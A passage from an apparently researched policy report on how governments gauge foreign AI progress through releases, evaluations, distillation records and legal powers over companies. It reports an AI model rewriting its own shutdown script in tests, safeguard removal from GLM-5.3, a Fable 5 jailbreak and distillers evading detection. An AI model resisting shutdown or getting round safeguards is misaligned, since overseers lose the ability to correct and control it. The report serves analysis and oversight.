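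DeepSeek has since adopted its own rules. Its policy of 3 December sorts each new model into one of three tiers, separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, sets out the conditions:

| Tier | How the model compares with others | Conditions for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Normal safety assessment |
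| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, below the frontier | Tests without the online service's filters; approval by the company's ethics committee; possibly a staged release |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | No release unless analysis shows a documented safety margin |

Because the tiers are relative, a strong open release by Moonshot or Zhipu would make it easier for DeepSeek to release a model of the same strength. But a DeepSeek model that had caught up with the American frontier would be in L3, the tier least likely to be released as weights, so the policy could also deprive foreign governments of their best evidence when they most need it. DeepSeek still says it is committed to open weights, and its own staff fill the committee that decides, so commercial pressure may well loosen the rules.

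So far, Beijing has prepared the means to close models but has hardly used them. When models have been closed, the companies themselves have usually done it.

Beijing has been less hesitant to restrict people. The Straits Times also reported in July that China had extended travel curbs to leading AI staff at private companies. Researchers learn much about each other's methods at conferences and over dinner, and foreign companies learn more when they hire a rival's engineers. Travel curbs reduce both, and a new offence of leaking AI technology would make researchers more guarded in the conversations they still had. Outsiders could learn as much as before from a model's weights, but they would have fewer people to ask how its developer built it.

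### Why released models can mislead

CAISI's eight-month lag for DeepSeek V4 Pro compares released models. The gap between unreleased ones can be larger or smaller.

Suppose a foreign developer releases a model on 1 December that matches a domestic model released on 1 April. The releases are eight months apart. Suppose also that the domestic model was ready on 1 January. If the foreign developer finished its model on 1 November, it was ten months behind, but if it finished on 1 June, it was only five months behind.

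In general, if the released-model lag is L months, and domestic and foreign developers hold models back for d and f months, then:

lag between internal models = L + d − f

| L | d | f | Lag between internal models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 1 | 10 months |
| 8 | 3 | 3 | 8 months |
| 8 | 3 | 6 | 5 months |
| 8 | 3 | 11 | None |

These inputs are illustrative. Testers can estimate L, and a government can ask its own companies about d, but f is unknown. A one-month error in f changes the answer by a month, so refining L from eight months to seven and a half helps little while f could plausibly be anything from one to six months.

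There are reasons to think that f has been small in China. Webster observes that Chinese companies lack the chips to serve many users while also training their next models, and that start-ups need the attention an open release brings to attract investors and staff. Such a company gains little by holding back a finished model. The reviews that DeepSeek now requires will presumably lengthen the delay, but nobody outside the company can say by how much.

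The delay also varies by subject. MiniMax is withholding some of M4's capabilities but not its general skill at coding or office work, so f may be a few weeks for software engineering and indefinite for breaking ciphers. A single figure for the lag would then be most misleading about cyberattacks, which many governments worry about most.

A change in f can also be mistaken for a change in the gap between internal models. Suppose Chinese developers began to hold models back for six months instead of one, and nothing else changed. The released-model lag would grow from 8 months to 13, while the lag between internal models stayed at 10. Officials who watched only released models would conclude that China was falling further behind. Ahmed reported in November that the gap might widen to nine months, and blamed export controls and the crackdown on distillation. That explanation may be correct,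 but longer delays before release could produce the same figure.

### What a tester can learn through an online service

The best remaining source of information about a closed model is its online service, which October's draft rules would leave open to foreigners. The service shows what customers get, including the speed and the price, which offer hints about the model's size and running costs. But Luong notes that Beijing subsidises access to Chinese models, so a low price may reflect policy rather than efficient engineering.

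The filters around a closed model are a serious obstacle for foreign testers. The evaluation group Concordia AI tested a version of DeepSeek V4 Pro with and without them. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that the model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of cases without the filters and 12% with them. A foreign tester who had only the filtered service would have seen the behaviour less than a third as often. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, explains that DeepSeek's policy requires the company to test a model without the filters before opening it, because the filters are not released with the weights.

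Foreign governments can learn from Concordia's report itself, since a Chinese evaluator may get a kind of access that they can't. However, DeepSeek commissioned the work, and a client can influence what an evaluator examines. The unflattering result is some evidence that this evaluation was more than publicity.

Online testing also shows the developer every question, so the tester can't rely on the same questions again. The tester can write new ones, but comparing models over time requires older models to answer them too, and the developer may have withdrawn those models. Some questions are too sensitive to send to a foreign company at all. For example, a detailed set of questions about nerve agents would reveal what the tester's government knows and fears.

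A government account that submits hundreds of hard hacking problems in an afternoon stands out, and the company could slow it down or give it a more cautious version of the model. Buying access through ordinary accounts makes the testing harder to spot but may break the terms of service, and heavy automated use can look like distillation. Testers can detect unannounced changes by asking the same set of questions every week, but they can't tell whether the developer altered the model, the filters or the hidden instructions that accompany each question.

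If a model builds a working attack through a filtered service, that is still good evidence that it has the ability, but a failure shows much less.

### What papers, filings and users add

Technical papers are the richest written source. DeepSeek promises to publish a model card with every release. This short document will give the model's architecture and number of parameters, describe the training data, summarise the test results and explain the decision to release. DeepSeek will publish the fuller technical report only where it considers this appropriate.

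Even a promotional article can support a useful estimate. MiniMax says in its announcement of M4 that the model uses 66 billion of its parameters for each token, the fragment of text that a model processes at one time. A common rule of thumb puts pre-training compute at about six operations per active parameter per token:

compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

Luong reports that Alibaba trained Qwen3-Max on 36 trillion tokens. If MiniMax used the same amount, M4's pre-training took about 6 × 66 billion × 36 trillion operations, or 1.4 × 10²⁵. That is a seventh of the compute threshold in the draft export rules, so M4 probably exceeds the rules' limits because of its size, not its compute. MiniMax says that reinforcement learning, a form of post-training, took the equivalent of another 20%. An analyst whose token estimate was off by half would still know roughly how large the effort was.

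The article also names Huawei's 950DT and T-Head's Zhenwu M890 among the chips that M4 uses, and describes a shortage of fast memory as a main constraint on MiniMax's research. This may be more useful than a benchmark score to officials who want to know whether chip controls are working. But MiniMax chose what to reveal and had an interest in impressing investors. It claims that M4 on Huawei's chip delivers three times the throughput of Kimi K3.1 on Nvidia's best, but this compares two different models, so it doesn't isolate the performance of the chips. Companies also usually publish papers when they release a product, so papers are least useful for learning about models that a company never releases.

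Job advertisements can give earlier warning. Several advertisements for engineers who know a particular chip would suggest that a company plans to train its next model on that chip, before it has anything to announce. But advertisements only show what a company intends, and many projects fail or change. A company that knows foreign analysts are reading can also word its advertisements vaguely or recruit through personal contacts.

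Patents are a slower source because patent offices generally publish applications 18 months after filing. Zhipu went from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 in only about two months. Applicants also have to explain their inventions, which gives companies good reason not to patent their most valuable training methods. Patents are better evidence of a company's long-term interests, such as chip design or robotics, than of what its current model can do.

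Company filings are more reliable on finances, because directors and auditors can face penalties for false accounts. MiniMax raised $619 million when it listed in Hong Kong, and it now has to report its revenue and spending. The totals put an upper limit on estimates of what it spent on chips and computing services, but they come out months late and don't show how much went into any one model. DeepSeek is harder to follow this way. It reportedly raised $15 billion in October from Tencent and the battery maker CATL, whose reports to shareholders may be the closest substitute for public accounts from DeepSeek itself.

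Users sometimes notice things that benchmarks miss. Shen reports that users praised GLM-5.2 as the first Chinese open-weight model reliable enough for everyday programming, which is hard to infer from a test score. User reports are also one of the few sources of information about models that a company offers only in its own country, because Chinese engineers who like a new tool may well say so online. However, these reports are anecdotes about unrecorded tasks, and enthusiasts write more of them than disappointed users do. They are also likely to become scarce where closure matters most, because the few institutions that receive M4's restricted capabilities will probably have to keep quiet about them.

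## What can a government learn by asking its own companies?

A developer that keeps its best model closed still leaves evidence of its work with companies abroad. Its engineers query rival models, it buys training data from foreign suppliers, and businesses in other countries build products on weights it published earlier. American AI companies have records of some of this activity. They also have staff who have worked on the same technical problems as DeepSeek's engineers, and models, some unreleased, that officials can compare with foreign ones. The US government gets most of this knowledge by consulting the companies, so it learns only what they notice and are willing to share.

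Distillation is the best-documented example, because a distiller's questions leave a record with the American company.

### How a company recognises a distillation campaign

A company that sells an online model can log what each account asks, when, from which network address and with whose credit card. A single request rarely looks suspicious. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. Plenty of ordinary customers might write that prompt, but it becomes suspicious when hundreds of accounts send variations of it tens of thousands of times, all targeting the same narrow skill.

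The company then looks for signs that one organisation controls the accounts. Anthropic said DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of requests at coordinated times. To identify the organisation, Anthropic compared network addresses and metadata (the technical details that accompany a request). In some cases, other companies had seen the same users on their own services.

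Distillers work hard to avoid detection. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so distillers there buy access from resellers, who spread the requests over many accounts and several cloud services. One such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it. Each American company therefore sees only part of a campaign, and probably misses some campaigns altogether.

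Companies can also accuse the wrong people. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that a large business customer or a benchmarking project is hard to distinguish from a distiller. The published counts could be too low or too high, and outsiders cannot check them.

### What the companies and the agencies reported

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

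| Developer | Exchanges | What the requests targeted | What linked them to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning; grading of answers; inoffensive replies to political questions | Metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Tool use; coding; data analysis; operating a computer; vision | Metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles |
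| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding; tool use | Metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its product plans |

OpenAI had written to the House Select Committee on China eleven days earlier, saying that DeepSeek was using "new, obfuscated methods" to get round OpenAI's defences and collect training material, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026). Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026) adds that OpenAI traced most of the hostile activity to China and a little to Russia. Google reported an attack of 100,000 queries on its Gemini model, according to Lawfare's *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*. In June, Anthropic told the Senate that Alibaba had used about 25,000 fraudulent accounts.

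The government repeated the accusation in April, when Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused mostly China-based actors of "industrial-scale campaigns" in a memo to agency heads, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In a joint advisory published on 8 September, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, the NSA, CISA and FBI named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu (as Z.AI). The agencies said these companies had extracted billions of tokens over millions of exchanges with Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024.

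The agencies also listed what each company took. Moonshot used data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and Alibaba used Claude and GPT-5 to improve its models' programming and customer service. MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for its internal software work, and tried to trick the tool into treating itself as a MiniMax product. Zhipu had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) also reports Zhipu's use of these models on that scale.

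Some of the details are inconsistent. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. GPT-5 may have helped with later versions of V3, but it can't have contributed to R1, the model that sent American technology shares down, because R1 had come out about seven months earlier. Moonshot's list includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI publishes for anyone to use. These slips don't discredit the main accusation, but they suggest that the agencies merged several companies' records without checking the result very carefully.

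The agencies say all this happened "likely with Chinese government awareness," which is an inference and a much weaker claim than state direction. SecureWorld notes that they present no direct evidence of state direction.

### What the records show about a foreign developer

Anthropic's record of the MiniMax campaign is the kind of information a government would most want. Anthropic noticed the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and could follow the work from data collection to launch. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. An official with access to these records would have known that a new MiniMax model was coming and that it would focus on programming and using software tools. Papers appear too late to provide this warning, and job advertisements are usually too vague.

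Such records also help estimate how long a foreign developer holds back a finished model, which outsiders most need to know to compare internal models. If a developer stopped collecting data for a model in March and released it in June, it can't have held the finished model back for much more than three months.

A company can infer some of a foreign developer's methods from the questions that developer sends to its model. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a marking scheme, and Anthropic concluded that DeepSeek was using the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning. DeepSeek also asked for inoffensive versions of questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to teach its own models to steer conversations away from censored subjects. A foreign government could hardly have learned about these methods from DeepSeek's finished models alone.

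But Anthropic's logs can't show how many chips MiniMax had or whether the copied answers improved its model. A developer is also likely to ask most about the things it does badly, so an official who relied on these logs might underestimate its strengths.

Beijing can also learn from the same traffic. Chinese officials can't download Claude, but companies that have sent it millions of questions must know its strengths and weaknesses fairly well, and those companies are subject to Chinese law.

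### How much of China's progress does distillation explain?

American policy depends heavily on how much of China's AI progress comes from distillation. Anthropic argues that people who don't know about distillation wrongly take that progress as proof that chip controls have failed. In testimony to the House Select Committee on China, Yusuf Mahmood said that DeepSeek used a distillation attack to create R1. Blocking a few thousand accounts could slow China down considerably if distillation explains most of its progress. But if distillation explains little of it, American officials who believe otherwise will keep expecting a slowdown that doesn't come.

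China's government has responded on the companies' behalf. In July, when American officials were threatening sanctions after the launch of Kimi K3, the Chinese Ministry of Commerce said in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026) that the accusations lacked evidence and a legal basis. It pointed out how soon Chinese models follow American ones, presumably meaning that the gap is too short for copying to explain. It also said that many American companies distil Chinese models. China rejected the American claims again the day after the September advisory, the Associated Press (2026) reported.

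The argument from timing is not very strong, since MiniMax switched to a new Claude model within a day. The ministry also does not help its case by denying that Chinese companies distil American models while defending distillation as something everybody does. But the ministry is right that nobody has published evidence that an outsider could test.

A rough calculation gives some sense of scale. Anthropic's three counts add up to about 16.5 million exchanges. It didn't say how long they were, but suppose that Claude's answers averaged 2,000 tokens, or perhaps 1,500 words:

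16.5 million exchanges × 2,000 tokens = 33 billion tokens

Alibaba trained Qwen3-Max on 36 trillion tokens, about a thousand times as many. Even if Anthropic detected only a tenth of the traffic, distilled answers could not have replaced pre-training. But they could have helped a great deal in post-training, where a small number of good examples can have a large effect.

DeepSeek's share is smaller still. At the same average length, its 150,000 exchanges come to 300 million tokens, which would cost $4,500 at $15 per million. The agencies call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out "the true cost" of distilled data. Unless DeepSeek took vastly more from other companies than from Anthropic, the agencies must mean what it would have cost DeepSeek to develop the abilities it gained from that data itself, rather than what it paid. That may be a large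 sum, but SecureWorld observes that the agencies offer no cost accounting of their own.

Zhipu's own security training probably accounts for much of the hacking ability of its model GLM-5.3, which is evidence against the view that copying explains nearly everything. On the hacking benchmark ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored well above Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models that Zhipu reportedly distilled. Zhipu could not easily have copied the ability from Anthropic's stronger Mythos Preview, which only selected organisations could use. The evidence is not conclusive, because GPT-5.5 may have been a better model to copy from and the scores come from different testers.

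Luong offers a rival explanation for China's progress, arguing that Chinese developers gain from publishing their models because others improve them and everyone can build on the results. The News' *China's open-source dominance threatens US AI lead* adds that using AI in Chinese factories and logistics produces data that developers can feed back into their models. Neither process leaves records with American companies, so a government that asks only them will hear much more about distillation than about either process.

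Distillation probably saved Chinese developers a good deal of post-training work, perhaps months, and the agencies are probably exaggerating when they call it the core of the developers' strategy. The current crackdown may provide better evidence than the logs. If American companies shut the distillers out and Chinese progress slows, distillation mattered a lot. However, chip controls could slow progress at the same time, which would make the cause harder to identify.

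### Expertise and a yardstick

American developers also help officials interpret foreign results. OpenAI began raising concerns about distillation privately soon after DeepSeek released R1, a year before its letter to the House committee. Officials who heard these concerns had a possible explanation for R1's low cost while commentators were still arguing over the headline figure. However, the explanation came from a competitor that R1 had embarrassed and whose estimate of its own lead now looked doubtful.

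Expert judgment is easier to trust when a test supports it, such as the American developer's comparison of GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the House committees' report also includes figures on removing GLM-5.3's safeguards, which cut its refusal rate from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6% for an estimated $4,400. CAISI can run such tests itself, but it needs American companies' cooperation to compare the results with their best models.

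CAISI gets that cooperation through voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first ones in August 2024, when CAISI was still the US AI Safety Institute. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that CAISI also renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

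According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026), CAISI can evaluate a model before and after its public release, and the developer may supply a version with reduced or no safeguards. Access to these versions makes comparisons with Chinese models fairer, because testers can remove the safeguards from GLM-5.3 themselves but need Anthropic to provide Claude without them. If CAISI compared a Chinese model without safeguards to an American one that still refused dangerous requests, the Chinese model would look relatively stronger than it is.

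The government also learns from pre-release testing roughly how long its own companies hold models back, one of the figures it needs to estimate the gap between internal models. But a company normally offers a model for testing because it plans to release it. CAISI could go months without seeing a model that a company means to keep for its own researchers.

Classified testing covers questions that companies can't answer. An AI company's staff may not know whether a model's advice on nuclear weapons is correct, because the facts are secret and the people who know them work for the government. Evaluators from other agencies can join CAISI's work through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security). With suitable clearances and secure computers, they could ask an American model and a downloaded Chinese one the same secret questions. The American company would have to let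 its model run on those computers, and it might never see the full results.

### What companies that use Chinese models know

A government can also question the customers of foreign developers. In April 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees opened an inquiry into American companies' use of Chinese models, announced in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026). They wrote to Airbnb and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, and added the delivery company DoorDash in July. All three provided documents and briefed the committees' staff. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) announced the results on 20 November.

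Airbnb told the investigators that it runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 customer support cases and calls a day. DoorDash reported that its staff had tried, or at least downloaded, the models of six or more Chinese companies. The company thought replacing one model that was part of a larger system could take six months, but that it could drop most of the others almost immediately.

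Companies that use Chinese models know which ones are good enough for real work, why they chose them over American ones and how hard they would be to give up. Officials can't learn this from benchmarks. The House Committee on Homeland Security also reviewed internal evaluation records, in which companies compare models on their own tasks with their own money at stake. A company has little reason to overrate a foreign supplier's model in these records, though it may care more about price than about the abilities that worry a defence ministry.

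The companies could say much less about the developers. Airbnb and DoorDash had no contract with a Chinese developer and had never paid one. For evidence of military use, the committees looked in Chinese procurement records and found a July tender that required DeepSeek for an army cyber training facility. American users of the same models would have had no reason to know about the tender.

Without contracts, the use of these models is also hard to track. An official can check invoices and customs forms to see how many companies buy a foreign chip, but a free download produces neither. DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost it at least $5,000 to run. Together they might have cost as little as $125,000, which few people would notice in a large company's accounts. The count excluded uses that cost less than $5,000.

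Businesses can also rename and adapt a model before they pass it on. Anysphere built Composer 2, the flagship model in Cursor, on a base model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and the public found out only because an independent developer recognised it. Anysphere knew, but a company that bought Cursor might not have, and it could have honestly told an investigator that it didn't use Chinese AI.

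Download counts are a poor substitute for asking companies which models they use. The committees report that Chinese models accounted for 41% of the past year's downloads on the leading site for open models. But an engineer may download a model ten times and never use it, and a single download can supply a product with millions of users. To address this, the committees propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. Some Chinese developers may also unintentionally make tracking easier, because their newer licences require certain large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

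Suppliers may know more about a developer's plans than users do. The committees cite a Forbes report, which they have not confirmed, that American data-labelling firms earn about $500 million a year by selling training data to Chinese AI developers. An order for thousands of worked examples in some field is a good sign of what the developer wants its next model to do. It is better evidence of intent than a job advertisement because the developer has to spend substantial money on it.

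Governments with no frontier developer of their own can ask all these questions too. A Brazilian or German ministry can ask local banks and retailers which foreign models they run, though it can't get Anthropic's logs by asking a domestic company.

### Why companies may tell less than they know

Companies that report a foreign threat usually have an interest in how the government responds. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with Chinese models that cost much less, and Anthropic presented its findings as an argument for the chip controls it already supported. Other American companies have the opposite interest. On 24 July, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a letter urging policymakers not to confuse a normal development technique with unlawful extraction. Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face also signed it. Nvidia sells chips, and Meta released a model in August whose training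 openly used the technique, which is called distillation. An official who consulted only one of these groups would get a very one-sided picture.

Evidence from one source can also seem to come from several. According to Caixin Global, OpenAI and Anthropic championed the investigation that led to the September advisory. The advisory repeats Anthropic's account of how MiniMax switched models within 24 hours, and the House report relies on the advisory. The agencies had other material as well, since they accused StepFun, which Anthropic had not mentioned in February. Still, a claim that appears in Anthropic's account, the advisory and the House report may have only one source.

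Companies also choose what to disclose. Anthropic published totals and conclusions but no logs, and it gave no dates for most of the activity. It has a decent reason, since a full account of its detection methods would help distillers avoid them. Developers are no more open about their own progress, which limits their value as a point of comparison. According to Bot Mutiny, the outside evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

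Sharing can also get a company into legal trouble. American law restricts what a provider may voluntarily disclose to the government from its customers' messages, and competitors that exchange information about customers must consider antitrust law. The agencies want AI companies, cloud providers and resellers to pool what they know, but SecureWorld notes that they don't say who would organise this or what legal protection the participants would need. A Chinese compliance specialist told Caixin that American companies had chosen lobbying over lawsuits because neither country's law clearly defines distillation. A lawsuit would at least have let the accused companies challenge the evidence.

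Answering candidly can hurt companies that use Chinese models. Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere cooperated, and the committees then named them in a report that compares Chinese models to Huawei's equipment. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) describes the report's findings as a caution to American firms. The report also recommends keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work. The next company to receive such a letter may well answer more briefly, or decide not to keep a list of the models it uses.

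Consulted access also lasts only as long as both sides want it. A company that disliked how officials used its information could let its agreement with CAISI lapse. Records of distillation can end even when the company and the government are cooperating, because Anthropic has strong commercial reasons to ban a distiller's accounts, and once it does, neither Anthropic nor the government can see what the distiller asks next. The agencies suggest giving suspected distillers subtly worse answers without telling them, which would keep them using the accounts for a while. But the suggestion is in a public document, so distillers now know to check for it.

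## When can a government compel its own companies to give access?

Companies that answer officials' questions voluntarily can stop, so governments also want the legal power to compel answers. No US federal law requires an AI developer to hand over an unreleased model for testing, even though the Commerce Department took two of Anthropic's models off the market in a single evening in June 2026.

Some US government powers would let officials see what domestic AI developers are doing, while others let them obtain records that American companies hold about foreigners.

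| Power | What the government gets | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty under the Defense Production Act | Domestic developers' training plans, security measures and test results | Ended in January 2025 |
| Customer identification by cloud providers | Foreign customers' identities; notice of their large training runs | Proposed in 2024; not final when President Biden left office |
| Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act | Communications of chosen foreigners abroad | Widened in 2024; came up for renewal in April 2026 |
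| Export controls | Buyers and uses of controlled chips; the ability to cut off foreign users | In use |
| Executive Order 14409 | Early access to American models with strong cyber abilities | In force; formally voluntary |

### Reports on domestic models

In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required American developers to report on their largest models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950. Section 705 of that act lets the government demand information from companies for national defence, and a company that wilfully refuses commits a crime. Developers had to report their training plans, how they protected the model weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

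The Commerce Department proposed a rule in September 2024 to make this routine. A company would have reported every quarter if it was training such a model or planned to within six months, so officials would often have heard about a training run before it began. A company would also have reported if it had a computing cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations a second. At full speed, such a cluster would reach the threshold for models in 10⁶ seconds, or about 12 days. In practice clusters run well below full speed, so a month is more realistic.

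President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, before Commerce had finalized the rule, and the duty ended with the order. A later president could revive the duty without new legislation, but only while section 705 is in force. Congress has to renew most of the act every few years.

California has filled a small part of the gap. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to send the state's emergency office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, by default every three months. But a company's summary of its own assessment is much weaker evidence than a test, and the state office that receives it has no role in following foreign AI.

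### Records about foreigners

A Chinese developer that can't buy enough advanced chips can rent them from an American cloud provider. Biden's 2023 order addressed this too. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* points out that the order had only two main categories of regulation, on AI companies and on cloud companies. The rule that the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 would have required cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers, make their foreign resellers do the same, and report any foreigner who trained a large model that could be used for malicious cyber activity.

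Of all the proposals, this one would have given the government the most direct information about foreign training runs, but it would still have missed a lot. By the estimate given earlier, MiniMax's M4 took roughly 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations to pre-train. If Commerce had applied the 10²⁶ threshold from Biden's order, MiniMax could have trained M4 entirely on American servers without triggering a report. Developers can also rent servers through shell companies, or from clouds that no American company owns. Commerce had not finalized this rule either when Biden left office. Trump's revocation removed the instruction about foreign training runs, but not his own January 2021 order on identifying cloud customers.

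Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the US government compel a provider to hand over foreigners' communications, including stored ones. A special court approves the categories of intelligence and the procedures for up to a year at a time. The government then chooses its targets, who must be non-Americans believed to be abroad, and does not need a separate warrant for each one.

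Congress widened the definition of a provider in April 2024, after the surveillance courts ruled that one company fell outside the old wording. The New York Times reported that the company ran a data centre. The definition now includes any service provider with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, except businesses such as hotels and restaurants. The Justice Department promised to apply the new wording only to the type of company in the court case, but a later administration could drop that promise. The same act extended section 702 for only two years, so it came up for renewal in April 2026.

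Section 702 could add to American companies' records of distillation, because a directive can require a company to hand over customers' messages that it couldn't legally volunteer. Large email and cloud companies certainly count as providers under the wider definition, and an AI company probably does too. But officials have to name a target first, so they can't use section 702 to search for developers they have never heard of. Engineers in Hangzhou also discuss their work mainly on Chinese services, which American directives don't cover.

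Export licensing produces a simpler record. An American company that wants to sell controlled chips to China has to tell the Commerce Department who will receive them, how many, and for what purpose. The department normally keeps applications confidential. But in November, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee used a power in the Export Control Reform Act to publish information from Nvidia's and AMD's applications, as announced in the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026).

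Officials can learn more about a foreign developer's compute from licence records than from any test of its models. However, these records don't cover smuggled chips. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in early December, members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive about chips allegedly diverted to China through a company called Megaspeed.

### Executive Order 14409, step by step

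The Trump administration's arrangement for early access almost failed before it started. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes how the White House invited the leaders of five AI companies to a signing ceremony in May, then cancelled it about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying in. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, had phoned Trump that morning. He reportedly told Trump that people in the industry feared a voluntary review would become a licensing system and slow American companies down.

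Trump signed a revised order on 2 June. The draft had provided for 90 days of government access before release, and the final version cut this to 30. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives the official text, and section 3 sets out the process:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA develop a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber abilities.
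2. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model has to be to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still developing qualifies.
4. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can prepare their defences.

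The agencies had 60 days to set this up. Section 3 also states that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the 30-day period ends when the trusted partners get the model. Press reports often wrongly described it as a review before public release. The order does not define a trusted partner or limit how long the partners may have the model to themselves, so a model could in theory stay with the government and a few favoured companies indefinitely.

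The process would give officials a narrow view of American AI. The benchmark covers only cyber ability, so a model that was unusually good at designing toxins but mediocre at hacking would not qualify. The 30-day period is also tied to a planned release, so the order, like CAISI's voluntary agreements, could miss a model that a developer keeps for its own researchers.

The benchmark is probably more useful than the early access for learning about foreign developers. The order refers to "AI models" in general, so the NSA can presumably run the same secret tests on a Chinese model it has downloaded and compare the scores.

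### How the Commerce Department stopped Anthropic

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used a different power. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a letter at 5:21 that Friday afternoon ordering it to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national. The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic decided it could be sure of complying only by switching both models off for everyone.

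The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5, the more widely available of the two models. From what Anthropic had seen, the technique was to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic replied that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same work without a jailbreak. It also said that no tester had yet found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities.

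The government has not published the letter or its legal basis, though Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports an official's confirmation that Commerce sent it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely basis. That act lets Commerce privately inform a company that it needs a licence for an activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Commerce has sent such "is informed" letters fairly regularly to chip companies about particular customers in China, but no earlier letter had covered every foreigner in the world.

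The act may also not cover online use of Fable, because the customer never receives a copy of it. In advisory opinions from 2009 onwards, Commerce treated remote use of computers in the United States as a service, not an export of the software. Commerce has wider powers over weapons-related activity, which can cover services, but to use them it would need some reason to think that ordinary users of Fable were contributing to weapons programmes.

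The US Commerce Department withdrew the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Customers got the models back the next day.

As Anthropic describes it, the directive stopped the company from serving customers but did not demand any information. Anthropic then had a strong incentive to tell officials whatever would get the controls lifted. A government can get a lot of access this way without a law requiring it. But it will tend to learn about whatever prompted the order, in this case one jailbreak and the safeguards against it, and little about the company's other work.

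### How OpenAI limited GPT-5.6

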